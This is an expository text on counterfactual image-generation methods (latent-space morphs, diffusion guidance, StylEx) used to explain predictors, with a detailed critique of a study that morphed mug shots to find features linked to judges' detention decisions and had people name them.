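The gap between 1.34 and 1.41 is small, but a different choice of code can widen it. Suppose we replace the first code number with w₁ = z₁/10 and keep w₂ = z₂, so that the generator becomes G(w) = (10w₁, 10w₁ + w₂, w₂). It still produces the same images. The latent gradient is now (10, 2), which moves the image in the direction (100, 102, 2), and the score rises by only 0.73 per unit of image distance. The third pixel hardly changes, although its weight in the score is twice that of the first. Two researchers with the same predictor and equally good generators could therefore show people quite different pairs because their generators arrange the codes differently.

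In general, this happens because a generator stretches some latent directions more than others. With the original codes in the example, moving in the direction (1, 1) changes the image by √3 times the distance moved in latent space, while moving in the direction (1, −1) changes it by exactly that distance. The factors √3 and 1 are the singular values of J. The plain latent step weights each direction by the square of its singular value, so here it favours (1, 1) by three to one. With faces, a feature that changes a lot with a small change of code, such as the lighting, could become more prominent in the morphs than its role in the predictor justifies.

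Dividing out the stretch corrects for this:

z_new = z + η (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇m(G(z))

The matrix JᵀJ converts code changes into image distances, because the squared length of the image change Jδ is δᵀJᵀJδ. In the example, the corrected step changes the image in the best direction, (0, 1, 1), with either choice of code. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that a latent gradient step approximately matches a gradient step along the manifold if the generator is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and the latent space has a suitable measure of distance. The error shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

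*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* adds a second term to JᵀJ. This term grows where the generator is uncertain, far from the codes of its training data, and so steers the search away from those regions. The main tests used tables of data, not images. On census records with 13 features, a classifier predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After 150 steps, the plain latent gradient had flipped 99% of the predictions and the corrected one 97%, but the plain method's results lay about eight times as far from the training data (0.41 against 0.05). The corrected search was slower, flipping only 70% of the predictions after 50 steps, compared with 99% for the plain gradient. It also takes a lot of computation for large images, because it requires the effect of every number in the code on the pixels, which a single backward pass doesn't supply.

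Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to people, so a correction based on it can only partly solve the problem. Zaher and colleagues replace JᵀJ with JᵀAJ, where the matrix A weights each change in the image by its visual effect. They build A from the internal responses of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. They argue that an ordinary network would be less suitable because tiny pixel changes can shift its internal responses as easily as its predictions.

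A StyleGAN also has more than one latent space. Its first few layers transform the initial code into another set of numbers, which later layers use to build the image. Goldwasser and Hooker morph in this second space, called StyleSpace, because earlier research had found that its numbers control separate visible properties more cleanly. Even with the same predictor and generator, the loop will generally produce different morphs in the two spaces.

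Ludwig and Mullainathan recognise that distance in latent space has to match visible difference, but their loop takes latent steps without correcting for how those distances stretch in the image. Their morphs raise the prediction while passing through realistic faces, but they aren't guaranteed to do so with the least visible change.

### From 13% to 41%

The economists first tried the loop on age. They started from the same synthetic face that steps in pixel space had spoiled, and steps in latent space turned it into a realistic face of an older man. They then replaced the age predictor with the detention predictor.

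Their main illustration takes one synthetic face from a predicted detention probability of 13%, about half the average rate of 23.3%, to 41%, nearly twice the average. A strip of images shows the stages in between, each with its own prediction. The strip is a by-product of the loop, which generates an image at every step anyway. It lets a viewer follow a change as it builds up, which is easier than comparing two finished faces. (A loop with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.35 and such small steps would have stopped almost exactly at those values, so the economists presumably used other settings for this pair.)

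The average prediction for real defendants is 12.7% in the bottom quarter of the validation cases and 33.2% in the top quarter, so the morph changes the prediction for a single face by more than the difference between those averages. Among real defendants, a 28-point difference in the prediction goes with a difference of about 19 or 20 points in the detention rate.

The published examples all show non-Hispanic white men because the economists wanted to avoid reinforcing stereotypes about minorities and crime, but participants in their experiments saw faces representative of all the defendants.

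### Adversarial change on the manifold

A morph can be realistic and still be an adversarial example, if it differs from the starting face only in details that people overlook. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept in a footnote that two almost identical mug shots could receive dramatically different predictions, but reply that such cases are very rare in nature and usually arise only when someone creates them on purpose.

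This answer is reasonable for real photographs but much weaker for morphs, because a morph is created on purpose, using the same calculation as an adversarial attack. Goldwasser and Hooker call their method "Counterfactual Attacks" and model it on a known attack that repeats small gradient steps on the pixels. Their method mainly differs by taking the steps in latent space, which they expect to keep the images on the manifold if the latent space represents the images well.

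Their results suggest that the restriction often works. On MNIST they used a 64-number code and a classifier with 97% accuracy. The classifier had mistaken one 6 for a 0. As the loop raised the probability of a 6, the stroke at the top left grew longer, which is plausibly what the classifier had missed. A 4 became a 9 when its left prong curled round and lengthened. On photographs of celebrities, three of six morphs for a "smiling" classifier obviously changed the expression. In the other three, it took a close look to see that the smile had appeared or disappeared. Goldwasser and Hooker judged the results themselves, on examples they selected, and did not compare the method with a wide range of alternatives.

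They also use separate models to score how much each morph changes a list of named attributes, much as Bender and colleagues do to measure sparsity. Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were all prominent in the scores for youth, attractiveness and femininity, averaged over 100 morphs. In one morph for perceived gender, the hair became noticeably shorter, but no score showed it because hair length was not on the list. The scores are also weak evidence against adversarial change because the attribute models take the latent code as input, not the picture, so a score can shift even when a viewer would see no difference.

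Theobald and colleagues found clear failures in latent space when they ran REVISE, which combines latent steps with its penalty for pixel distance, on the same handwritten digits. The images were generally better and less noisy than those from pixel steps, but one 5 became an arbitrary symbol that the classifier labelled a 1 with a probability of at least 99%. Replacing the classifier with a group of 50 and averaging their errors improved the results only marginally, if at all. Agreement among several similar predictors therefore doesn't guarantee that a change is meaningful.

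Their explanation is that few images lie between a clear 5 and a clear 1, so a classifier trained on pixels can place its boundary almost anywhere in the gap. Training also encourages it to make the change from "5" to "1" as abrupt as possible. An autoencoder reserves most of its latent space for common images and squeezes the gap into a thin layer, so an abrupt boundary in the gap lies close to realistic images in latent space. The gradient leads into this layer, the probability jumps to 99%, and the loop stops at an image that is neither digit.

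To test this account, Theobald and colleagues moved in a straight line between the latent codes of two digits and recorded the probability of the second digit along the way. They tested 50 classifiers trained on images and 50 trained directly on the latent codes. The probability curves rose smoothly for the classifiers trained on codes. For those trained on images, the curves were flat, then very steep, and sometimes had several peaks where a search could get stuck.

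Clarity, Theobald and colleagues' own method, therefore trains a group of classifiers on the codes and follows their average gradient. It produced a recognisable 1 from the difficult 5. It is also up to ten times faster, since the gradient no longer has to pass through the generator. However, its classifiers are less accurate, averaging 96% on new digits compared with about 99% for those trained on images. When changing hair colour in celebrity photographs, Clarity and REVISE gave similar results overall, though REVISE sometimes also changed a person's gender or added makeup. Theobald and colleagues call these findings on faces mostly preliminary.

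Clarity can't explain a predictor that somebody else has already trained, so it can't be used to audit an existing system. This matters less in a search for hypotheses about judges, because the economists want to know what in a face is associated with detention, and any predictor that captures this well would do, including one trained on codes. However, they would first have to invert tens of thousands of real mug shots, and the predictor could never learn from details lost in the inversion. Losing much of that detail would be a serious problem because the AUC is only 0.625 to begin with.

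Zaher and colleagues argue that an adversarial example can be a realistic image, and cite several studies that produced realistic ones with generative models. They think a search that takes local gradient steps from a single image is especially likely to end at such an example, even if it corrects for the stretching of latent space, because local steps use no information about what lies further along the manifold. Their own method therefore begins with a path between two real images. They also argue that a distance measure based on robust visual features can separate explanations from adversarial examples, which earlier critics held no distance measure could do. The low perceptual distances of their results on animal photographs support this claim, but those distances come from another neural network rather than from people.

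Unlike images of different digits, the faces of detained and released defendants do not form separate clusters with an empty gap between them, so the detention predictor was less likely to develop the abrupt boundaries that trapped REVISE. But going from 13% to 41% takes only 1.54 points of log-odds, compared with 9.2 for a digit that goes from 1% to 99%, and a smaller change in the score is easier to produce by altering the image in ways nobody would notice.

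The morphs can't have been wholly adversarial, because viewers learned with practice to pick the face with the higher prediction more often than chance. This still doesn't show which part of the change raised the prediction. A morph might trim a beard and also alter the skin texture imperceptibly, and viewers would report the beard even if the texture caused most of the increase. With digits, a person can look at the result and say whether it is a 1, but there is no such check for detention, because nobody can tell from a face whether a judge would jail that person.

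## Other ways to generate the pairs

Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug-shot loop recomputes the gradient for each face at every step and uses a GAN trained without reference to the predictor. Other researchers have changed one or both of these choices. From 2019 to 2021 they worked mostly with GANs and autoencoders, but diffusion models have since become the usual choice. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that researchers switched because diffusion models train stably and produce good images, whereas GANs are often unstable to train and variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images.

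### One direction for all images

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to see what makes a photograph memorable. They took an existing predictor of memorability and BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. They then learned a single direction θ in latent space for all images. Moving any code a distance α along θ should raise the predicted score by α, so they chose θ to minimise the average squared miss:

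min over θ: E[(m(G(z + αθ)) − m(G(z)) − α)²]

The average covers 400,000 random codes z, each with a random α between −0.5 and 0.5. BigGAN also takes a category as an input, and the researchers left it unchanged, so an image of a cheeseburger still shows a cheeseburger after morphing.

A short calculation shows how θ relates to the gradients of single images. Write g for the latent gradient Jᵀ∇m at a given code. For small α the prediction changes by about α g·θ, so the best θ makes g·θ as close to 1 as possible on average. The solution is

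θ = (E[ggᵀ])⁻¹ E[g]

which is an adjusted average of the gradients. Anything that pulls in opposite directions for different images cancels out. Take again the imaginary predictor for which a beard raises the risk of young men and lowers that of older men. Suppose the second code number controls the beard, the gradient is (1, 1) for young men and (1, −1) for older men, and there are equally many of each. Then E[ggᵀ] is the identity matrix, E[g] is (1, 0), and θ is (1, 0), which leaves beards alone. Every face would show the same change, which helps a viewer who is looking for a consistent difference, but no viewer could learn from these faces that the predictor uses beards.

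A shared direction should also fall short of the change it aims for, because it suits no image perfectly. In a test on 1,500 starting images, the predicted score rose by 0.68 for each unit of α instead of 1. (The predictor may also respond less to large changes.)

Goetschalckx and colleagues looked through the resulting strips and named the changes themselves. As α rose, the subject became larger, more central, and rounder or squarer; the colours became brighter, stronger and often redder; the scene became simpler; and dogs' eyes became more expressive. Software could measure all of these changes except the one in the eyes, and every measurement rose with α.

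They also tested the images on online workers, who watched a stream of pictures, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key when one repeated. The log-odds of recognising a repeat rose by 0.19 for every 0.1 increase in α. (The article's text has 0.01 here, which does not fit its own coefficient of 1.92 per unit.) A picture at α = 0.2 therefore had a little over twice the odds of recognition of one at −0.2. In a separate test, workers could tell generated images from real ones about equally well at every value of α, so a loss of realism does not explain the effect. No single named change fitted the memory results as well as α did, so changes that nobody named may also contribute.

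In *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022) learned several directions that raise the same score by similar amounts but change the image in visibly different ways.

### Conditional generators and one-step gradients

Progressive exaggeration, a method Singla and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a GAN whose generator takes an image x and a requested change α in the prediction, and returns an altered image G(x, α). *DISSECT* (2021) describes this method's training objective. A discriminator rewards realistic images, and a second term penalises any gap between the requested and actual change in the prediction. That term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions.

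Once trained, the generator needs no further gradients and produces each altered image in one pass. Requesting progressively higher predictions produces a strip of images. But every new predictor needs a new generator. *DISSECT* also notes that the method finds only one pathway to a different prediction. If a predictor used both grooming and heaviness, the generator could reach every requested prediction by changing grooming alone, and the images would not reveal that the predictor also uses heaviness.

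Cohen and colleagues' Gifsplanation (2021) is much lighter. An autoencoder converts a real photograph into its code z, and software computes the latent gradient once, at that code. The decoder then draws the images at several distances λ along a straight line:

z_λ = z + λJᵀ∇m(G(z))

Shown in order, the images form a short animation, which gives the method its name. The method works like the mug-shot loop but calculates the gradient once instead of hundreds of times. However, the gradient is reliable only near the starting code, so the prediction may stop rising as the codes move farther along the line.

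### Testing style coordinates one at a time

A morph along a gradient changes every relevant property at once, and viewers have to separate those properties by eye. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduces StylEx, a method meant to separate them beforehand. It uses StyleSpace, a StyleGAN latent space in which one number, called a style coordinate, often controls one visible property.

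An ordinary generator may fail to reproduce the details a predictor relies on, because it is trained without the predictor. StylEx therefore trains a new StyleGAN2 together with an encoder. The encoder turns each training image x into a code, and the generator rebuilds the image from this code and the predictor's output for x. The training objective penalises unrealistic images, differences between x and the rebuilt image x′ (in pixels, in LPIPS and in the code), and any difference between the predictions for x and x′. The last penalty keeps the generator from dropping details that affect the prediction.

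A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that affect the prediction. To find those that make images more "dog", it runs as follows:

1. Collect images that the classifier does not label "dog".
2. For each image, change one style coordinate up and then down, and record how much each change raises the classifier's score for "dog". Do this for every coordinate.
3. Average the results over all the images. Discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
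4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
5. Remove the images whose score this change raised by more than a set threshold, since it already explains them.
6. Return to step 4 with the remaining images, averaging again, until enough coordinates are found or no images remain.

The search uses only the classifier's outputs, but it needs many of them. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the StyleSpace of a StyleGAN2 for portraits has 9,088 coordinates, so testing each in both directions takes 18,176 generated images per starting image. The averaging in step 3 also has the same weakness as a shared direction. If a beard had opposite effects on the classifier's output for young and older men, those effects would tend to cancel out.

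Lang and colleagues ran two tests of the selected coordinates with people. In the first, participants saw four animations. The two on the left showed one coordinate changing in different images. One of the two on the right showed the same coordinate, and the other showed a different one. Participants had to pick the match, so guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, which selects the coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 whose values differ most between the two labels. Lang and colleagues also measured how many of 1,000 images changed label when they altered up to ten coordinates.

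| Classifier | Correct matches, StylEx | Correct matches, Wu | Images flipped, StylEx | Images flipped, Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% | 93.9% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% | 25.0% | 1.0% |

In the second test, other participants watched four animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. All the descriptions had at least one word in common for every StylEx coordinate but one, compared with fewer than half of Wu and colleagues' coordinates. The researchers tested only faces and cats and dogs, because laypeople know how to describe them. The agreement may not carry over to less familiar images.

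Training the generator together with the classifier mattered most for small details. Without joint training, the share of flipped images fell from 91.2% to 58.2% for leaves and from 66.7% to 18.9% for species of wild cat, but only from 93.9% to 93.0% for perceived age. So an ordinary generator may be enough for faces, at least for properties as visible as age.

StylEx would be harder to apply to the detention predictor. The classifiers it was used to explain were at least 95% accurate, and it works best when a few coordinates have large effects. Changing the classifier's decision on 94% of the cat and dog images took 40 coordinates. If detention risk depends on many small changes, a list of single coordinates could miss much of it, whereas a gradient morph would combine those changes in one image.

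As a compromise, Li and colleagues use existing face-analysis software to find the latent directions that change, for example, the outline of the face but not its colour. They then keep only the part of the classifier's gradient that lies in those directions. The researchers know what the resulting morph means because they chose the feature in advance, so the method tests candidate features but does not reveal others.

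### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from images to which its makers have added noise. At noise level t, the noisy version of an image x is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.64, for instance, the image keeps 80% of its original contrast and the noise has a weight of 0.6. A neural network learns to estimate ε, so that the model can remove it a little at a time.

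To make a counterfactual, researchers add only part of the noise to an existing image, which erases its details but keeps its layout. They then remove the noise step by step, and at each step the predictor's gradient pushes the image towards the desired prediction. Bayes' rule explains why the two can be added together:

∇log p(x | y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y | x)

The left side is the direction towards images typical of outcome y. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which is the direction towards more realistic images. The second term is the direction that raises the predictor's probability of y. In the mug-shot loop, the generator always keeps the image on the manifold, whereas here the image can drift off it and the diffusion model pulls it back at every step.

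The probability p(y | x) must come from a predictor, but ordinary predictors are not trained on noisy images, so their gradients on such images are unreliable. One solution is to train a second predictor on noisy images, but then the counterfactuals explain that predictor instead of the original. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid this problem.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* introduced DiME, the first method to apply diffusion models to counterfactuals. At each step, DiME removes all the noise from a copy of the noisy image, computes the gradient on the clean copy, multiplies it by 1/√ᾱ_t, and applies it to the noisy image. The gradient combines three terms, which push the image toward the desired prediction, keep it visually similar to the original, and keep pixel differences small.

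Cleaning a copy at every step takes a lot of computation. With the standard settings, the process starts at step 60, so it needs 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. This agrees with the roughly 1,800 steps per image that Oueslati and colleagues report.

### Faster guidance and smaller edits

The clean image can also be estimated in one step. Rearranging the noise formula gives

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

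where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. The result is much cheaper but also much rougher. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, measured what this costs on celebrity photographs that a classifier had to relabel as smiling or not smiling. With one-step estimates alone, the flip rate was only 55.2% and the FID was 95.76, compared with 97.2% and 3.17 for DiME. Making the gradient eight times stronger brought the flip rate to 100%, but the FID was still 15.94 and the images had visible flaws.

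MaskDiME solves this by restricting where the image can change. At each step it selects the pixels with the largest gradients, 5% of them for smiling and 10% for age, and resets the rest to their original values. This lowered the FID to 0.71 and kept the flip rate at 100%. The method is over 30 times faster than DiME and needs no new training. It also works beyond faces. In street scenes, it flipped every prediction of whether a car should go forward or slow down. On three pairs of similar ImageNet categories, such as sorrel horses and zebras, it flipped at least 99.7% of the images, while DiME flipped none.

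*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level throughout. It mixes 60% of the image with 40% noise and adjusts this mixture up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a network trained for the purpose predicts the clean image in one step, and the classifier evaluates it. The method stops once the target label reaches a probability of 85%. It made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, but training the network first took 20 hours on four graphics processors.

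*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the latest of these methods, works on images that an autoencoder has compressed. Its generative model uses flow matching, which gives at every moment the direction v in which the image must move to become realistic. The push from the predictor's gradient can point partly against v. When it does, CLEAR reduces only the opposing part, and reduces it more when the conflict is stronger. With v = (1, 0), for example, a push of (−1, 4) becomes about (−0.5, 4), and a push of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4). CLEAR takes 20 steps per image, requires no new training, and runs 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME.

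All four methods have results for "smiling" on CelebA-HQ, a set of 256-by-256-pixel celebrity portraits. Face similarity compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two faces, and the last column gives the average number of listed facial attributes that changed.

| Method | Flip rate | FID (lower is better) | sFID (lower is better) | Face similarity (higher is better) | Attributes changed |
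|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.5 | 18.1 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 2.0 | 17.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.2 | 17.4 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

The newer methods are clearly better than DiME, but they copy most pixels from the original image, so FID exaggerates the improvement. From DiME to FiRe, FID falls by 89% but sFID by only 35%.

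Like pixel distance, the masks favour local features such as a smile. Heaviness, a feature from the mug shots, involves the cheeks, jaw and whole outline of the face, so a method that keeps most of the photograph fixed might show little of it.

### Concepts and directions in place of gradients

Oueslati and colleagues avoid the problem of noisy images by building a classifier into the diffusion model. In their method, C-VCE, the denoising network must pass through a layer that estimates named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", and it learns to do so from noisy images. To make a counterfactual, a user switches one concept on or off. The method then compares the network's noise estimate with the switch, ε(c′), and without it, ε(∅), and exaggerates the difference:

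ε̂ = (1 + w)ε(c′) − wε(∅)

A larger w produces a stronger change. A mask based on a classifier's gradient keeps the rest of the image in place. For "smiling" on celebrity photographs, C-VCE had a flip rate of 97.9%. L-DVCE, an earlier method that applies a classifier's gradient to compressed images, had a flip rate of 99.8%. C-VCE's average pixel difference was 31% smaller, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE.

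A second experiment tested whether each method could add beards to women, a combination that hardly occurs in the training photographs. L-DVCE flipped the classifier's output for 74.8% of the images, often with visible flaws, and C-VCE flipped it for 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues describe C-VCE's low rate as respect for the correlations in the data. It is a drawback for auditing, because a predictor that responded strongly to a rare combination would appear not to respond at all. C-VCE also needs a list of named concepts in advance, so it can't reveal a feature that has no name.

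Other researchers have returned to shared directions. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, look for directions in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder that change a classifier's decisions across a whole collection of images, and they do this without the classifier's gradient. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, use the latent space of a large existing image model instead. For faces this is CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers z, and Bender and Morik fit a linear score w·z that imitates the predictor. They choose a set of directions v, for example those along which the codes vary most, and move z along one direction at a time by

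δ = −2 (w·z)/(w·v) · v

This flips the sign of the score. If the score is 1.5 and w·v is 0.5, the code moves by −6 along v and the score becomes −1.5. A diffusion model then draws the new code as an image. If the predictor barely uses a direction, with w·v at 0.05, the move would be ten times as long and could leave the range of realistic images. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their moves do this.

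The method needs only the predictor's outputs. It produces about 12 faces per second, compared with about one every 100 seconds for DiME on the same processor. However, its images depend on how well the linear score approximates the predictor.

### The families compared

| Method | Access to the predictor | Cost | Smooth strip of images? | One direction for all images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug-shot loop | Gradient at every step | Hundreds of steps per image | Yes | No |
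| GANalyze | Gradient while learning the direction | Training once per predictor, then one pass per image | Yes | Yes |
| Progressive exaggeration | Gradient while training the generator | A new generator per predictor, then one pass per image | Yes | No |
| Gifsplanation | One gradient per image | One decoder pass per frame | Yes | No |
| StylEx | Gradient in training, outputs in the search | A new generator per predictor and a test of every coordinate | Yes, for each coordinate | Yes, several |
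| DiME, MaskDiME, FiRe, CLEAR | Gradient at every step | About 1,800 denoising steps (DiME) to at most 15 updates (FiRe) per image | Not directly | No |
| C-VCE | Gradient for the mask | A generator trained on labelled concepts, then 200 steps per image | Yes, by raising w | No, but all images share the concepts |
| Disentangled diffusion autoencoder | Outputs only | A fraction of a second per image | Yes, by moving only part of the way | Yes, several |

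Methods that guide a diffusion model by gradient don't naturally produce a strip of gradually changing images, because the images between start and finish are partly noise. The model's estimates of the clean image at each step can serve as a rough substitute. A researcher could also rerun the method with a series of target probabilities and the same random noise, but this takes several times as much compute.

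The economists who ran the mug shot search used their own predictor, so they had access to its internals. Companies often sell predictors that return only an output. StylEx could not train its generator with such a predictor, and of the methods in the table, only the disentangled diffusion autoencoder could use one as is.

### Do better scores make the differences easier to name?

There is some reason to expect this, because fewer irrelevant changes leave fewer false hypotheses that fit a pair. The average number of changed attributes fell from 2.63 with DiME to 1.22 with FiRe. MaskDiME's images also depend less on chance than DiME's. Guo and colleagues made five counterfactuals of each photograph with different random noise and compared them by perceptual distance. DiME's versions differed by 0.21 on average, often in irrelevant parts of the background, so a viewer could easily report something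 that came only from the noise. MaskDiME's versions differed by 0.04.

Nobody has tested this expectation directly. In the main experiments on MaskDiME, FiRe, C-VCE and the disentangled diffusion autoencoder, viewers did not describe what had changed, and software calculates all the measures chosen for CLEAR. Only StylEx had people name the changes, and its results do not support a close link between the flip rate and how clear a change is to viewers. StylEx flipped 25.0% of the cat and dog images and 91.2% of the leaf images, yet participants matched the cat and dog coordinates slightly more often. For leaves, participants matched Wu and colleagues' coordinates, which flipped only 14.6% of the images, as easily as StylEx's.

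Because the flip rate also counts adversarial changes, Bender and Morik use a stricter measure. They train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the original and count a flip only if both classifiers change their label. On a classifier for blond hair, DiME scored 20.0% and ACE 26.5%, whereas both usually exceed 90% on the ordinary measure for smiling. Adversarial changes may not explain the whole gap, because the two tasks differ and the blond-hair classifier was trained on photographs in which hair colour almost always went with gender. The disentangled diffusion autoencoder scored 42.0%. SCE, the earlier method by Bender and colleagues, which takes about 50 seconds per image, scored highest at 92.0%. These figures suggest that a flip rate near 100% is weak evidence of what people would see, although a second neural network is also a poor substitute for a human viewer.

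Optimizing for the usual scores may even make differences harder to name, because smaller changes score better. When Zeng and colleagues let FiRe continue after it had reached the target probability, the classifier's output shifted further, but the FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 and more of the other attributes changed. Stopping at the earliest sufficient edit therefore gives a better benchmark score, but a person who has to put the difference into words may prefer a larger one.

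The benchmarks for faces also mostly use smiling and age, which everyone can already name. So even a naming test on these images would not show which method works best for a feature that nobody had listed beforehand, such as heaviness in the mug shots.

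## How people turn image pairs into named features

People have to name the difference that a morphed pair shows. Their answer is useful only if it describes an interpretable feature, a property of images that people can put into words and that other people can then rate reliably.

An answer can fail either half of this definition. Ludwig and Mullainathan gave their assistants "ears" as an example of a comment too vague to measure, since it doesn't specify what about the ears should change. At the other extreme, someone may sort faces correctly without being able to explain how. A researcher can't learn anything about the next defendant from an unexplained claim that judges jail one group of defendants more often than another. The claim that skin color affects detention can be applied to the next defendant. It also raises new questions, such as whether skin color affects police decisions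 too, and whether it matters less at night, when it is harder to see.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, write a human-interpretable feature as a function h(x) that assigns every image a number, for example a grooming score from 1 to 9. Countless rules for combining pixels also assign every image a number, but hardly any of them mean anything to people. People can recognize a meaningful feature when they see it but can't list all such features beforehand, a version of what the economist David Autor calls Polanyi's paradox. Researchers therefore can't give a computer a complete list to test, so the method shows people examples and relies on them to recognize the meaningful features.

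### The Rorschach problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan chose not to examine the pairs themselves, although that would have been simplest and Goetschalckx and colleagues had done it with their more and less memorable pictures. They wanted to avoid what they call the "Rorschach test problem", after the psychological test in which people describe what they see in ink blots. Researchers who study the morphs might project their own ideas onto them. Nobody could then tell whether a good hypothesis came from the images or from the researchers' imagination, and it would be hardest to tell with experts who have a record of good ideas.

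A hypothesis that comes from one person's creativity can still be useful. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention two that Swanson proposed in the 1980s: that fish oil may relieve Raynaud's syndrome and that magnesium affects migraines. But such a hypothesis wouldn't show that the method works, and another team using the same method might come up with a different one.

To name the features, Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited subjects through Prolific and Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two websites where people do short tasks for pay. Each subject looked at 50 pairs and guessed which image in each was higher on the quantity that the morph had changed. Subjects saw the right answer after every guess, so they could learn what to look for, and earned a small bonus for each correct guess. (In a version with real photographs, they received $3 for taking part and could earn another $2.50 by getting all 50 pairs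 right.) After the last pair, they described the difference in their own words. If many subjects independently describe the same thing, Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the images convey it and that the result doesn't depend on one person's inspiration.

### A test with a known answer

The two economists first tested the whole procedure on age, a feature everyone can name. They made 100 age-morphed pairs and showed each subject a random 50, telling them only that the two images in each pair differed in some hidden way. The first ten pairs were practice. On the other 40, subjects picked the older face 97.8% of the time.

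The descriptions took more work because one comment could contain several ideas ("wrinkles, gray hair, tired"). The economists removed punctuation, capital letters and filler words, then gave the comments to three research assistants who had no other role in the project. The assistants devised their own categories to cover all the responses, which could be physical descriptions such as "thick eyebrows" or impressions such as "energetic". Age or hair color accounted for 81.5% of the descriptions.

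So viewers can learn a feature from morphed pairs and report it, at least when the feature is as easy as age, which adults have judged all their lives and have plenty of words for. Counting hair color as a success is also generous, because someone who read only the answers about hair color might conclude that the predictor detects gray hair.

### Guessing the detention prediction

The economists then showed 54 subjects 50 pairs each, this time morphed using the detention predictor. These subjects knew the task was about detention, since they had to say which defendant in each pair would be detained. At first they did little better than chance, but their accuracy had risen by more than ten percentage points after 20 pairs and reached 67% after 30.

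| Pairs shown | What counted as the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Morphed by age | The face morphed to look older | 97.8% |
| Morphed by detention risk | The face with the higher prediction | Near 50% at first, 67% after 30 pairs |
| Real mug shots, matched on gender, race and age group | The defendant who was in fact detained | 51.4% |

The subjects' slow start is evidence that they weren't just applying their existing ideas about who goes to jail. If they had been, and those ideas had matched the morphs, they would have done well from the first pair. Instead, they had to learn the pattern from the images and the feedback.

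Still, 67% is far below the accuracy for age. A group would average 67% if everyone recognized the right answer in about a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest (0.34 + 0.66/2 = 0.67), or if a third of the subjects had learned the pattern perfectly and the others had learned nothing. With 54 subjects, the accuracy in any single round has a standard error of about six points, so the rise is more certain than the exact figure.

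Ludwig and Mullainathan compare the 67% with the 51.4% for real mug shots and conclude that morphing made the relevant difference easier to see. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a perfect score is possible on morphed pairs but not on real ones. Even the predictor picks out the detained defendant in only 62.5% of random real pairs. It would probably do worse on the pairs in this experiment, because both defendants in each pair were the same gender, and gender accounts for much of the variation in its predictions. Subjects also learned less from feedback on real pairs, since a sensible guess was often wrong.

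A fairer test would check how often people pick the face with the higher prediction in a real pair. Some evidence suggests that their guesses follow the predictions. In the economists' regression, a face every subject picked would have a prediction about four percentage points higher than a face nobody picked.

### From comments to "well-groomed"

Common words in the subjects' descriptions included "shaved", "cleaner", "length", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Three assistants, who did not know the study's findings, again sorted the comments into categories. A comment counted towards a category if at least two of them had put it there. By this count, nearly 40% of the subjects had named how well-groomed the defendant looked. On average, each assistant matched a comment to 5% of the categories, so a second assistant sorting at random would have confirmed about 5% of the first's matches,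 but the actual rate was 60%.

The sorting still left room for judgment. Several of the most common words concern shaving and hair length, so a narrower label such as "facial hair" would have covered many of the same comments. The 60% figure shows that different readers group the comments in similar ways, but not that "well-groomed" is the best name for what changed in the images. The label matters because every later step uses it instead of the original comments.

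### How much agreement proves

The best evidence that people mention grooming because of what the morphs contain, and not whenever they look at mug shots, comes from 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society. Ludwig and Mullainathan first asked them how judges decide whom to detain, and race was the only aspect of appearance that came up. The staff then made 360 guesses about the outcomes for pairs of real mug shots and explained what they thought mattered in a defendant's looks. A few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face, the feature that emerged from the second round of morphs, but other features came up far more often. Their guesses were nevertheless about as accurate as the predictor's on the same cases.

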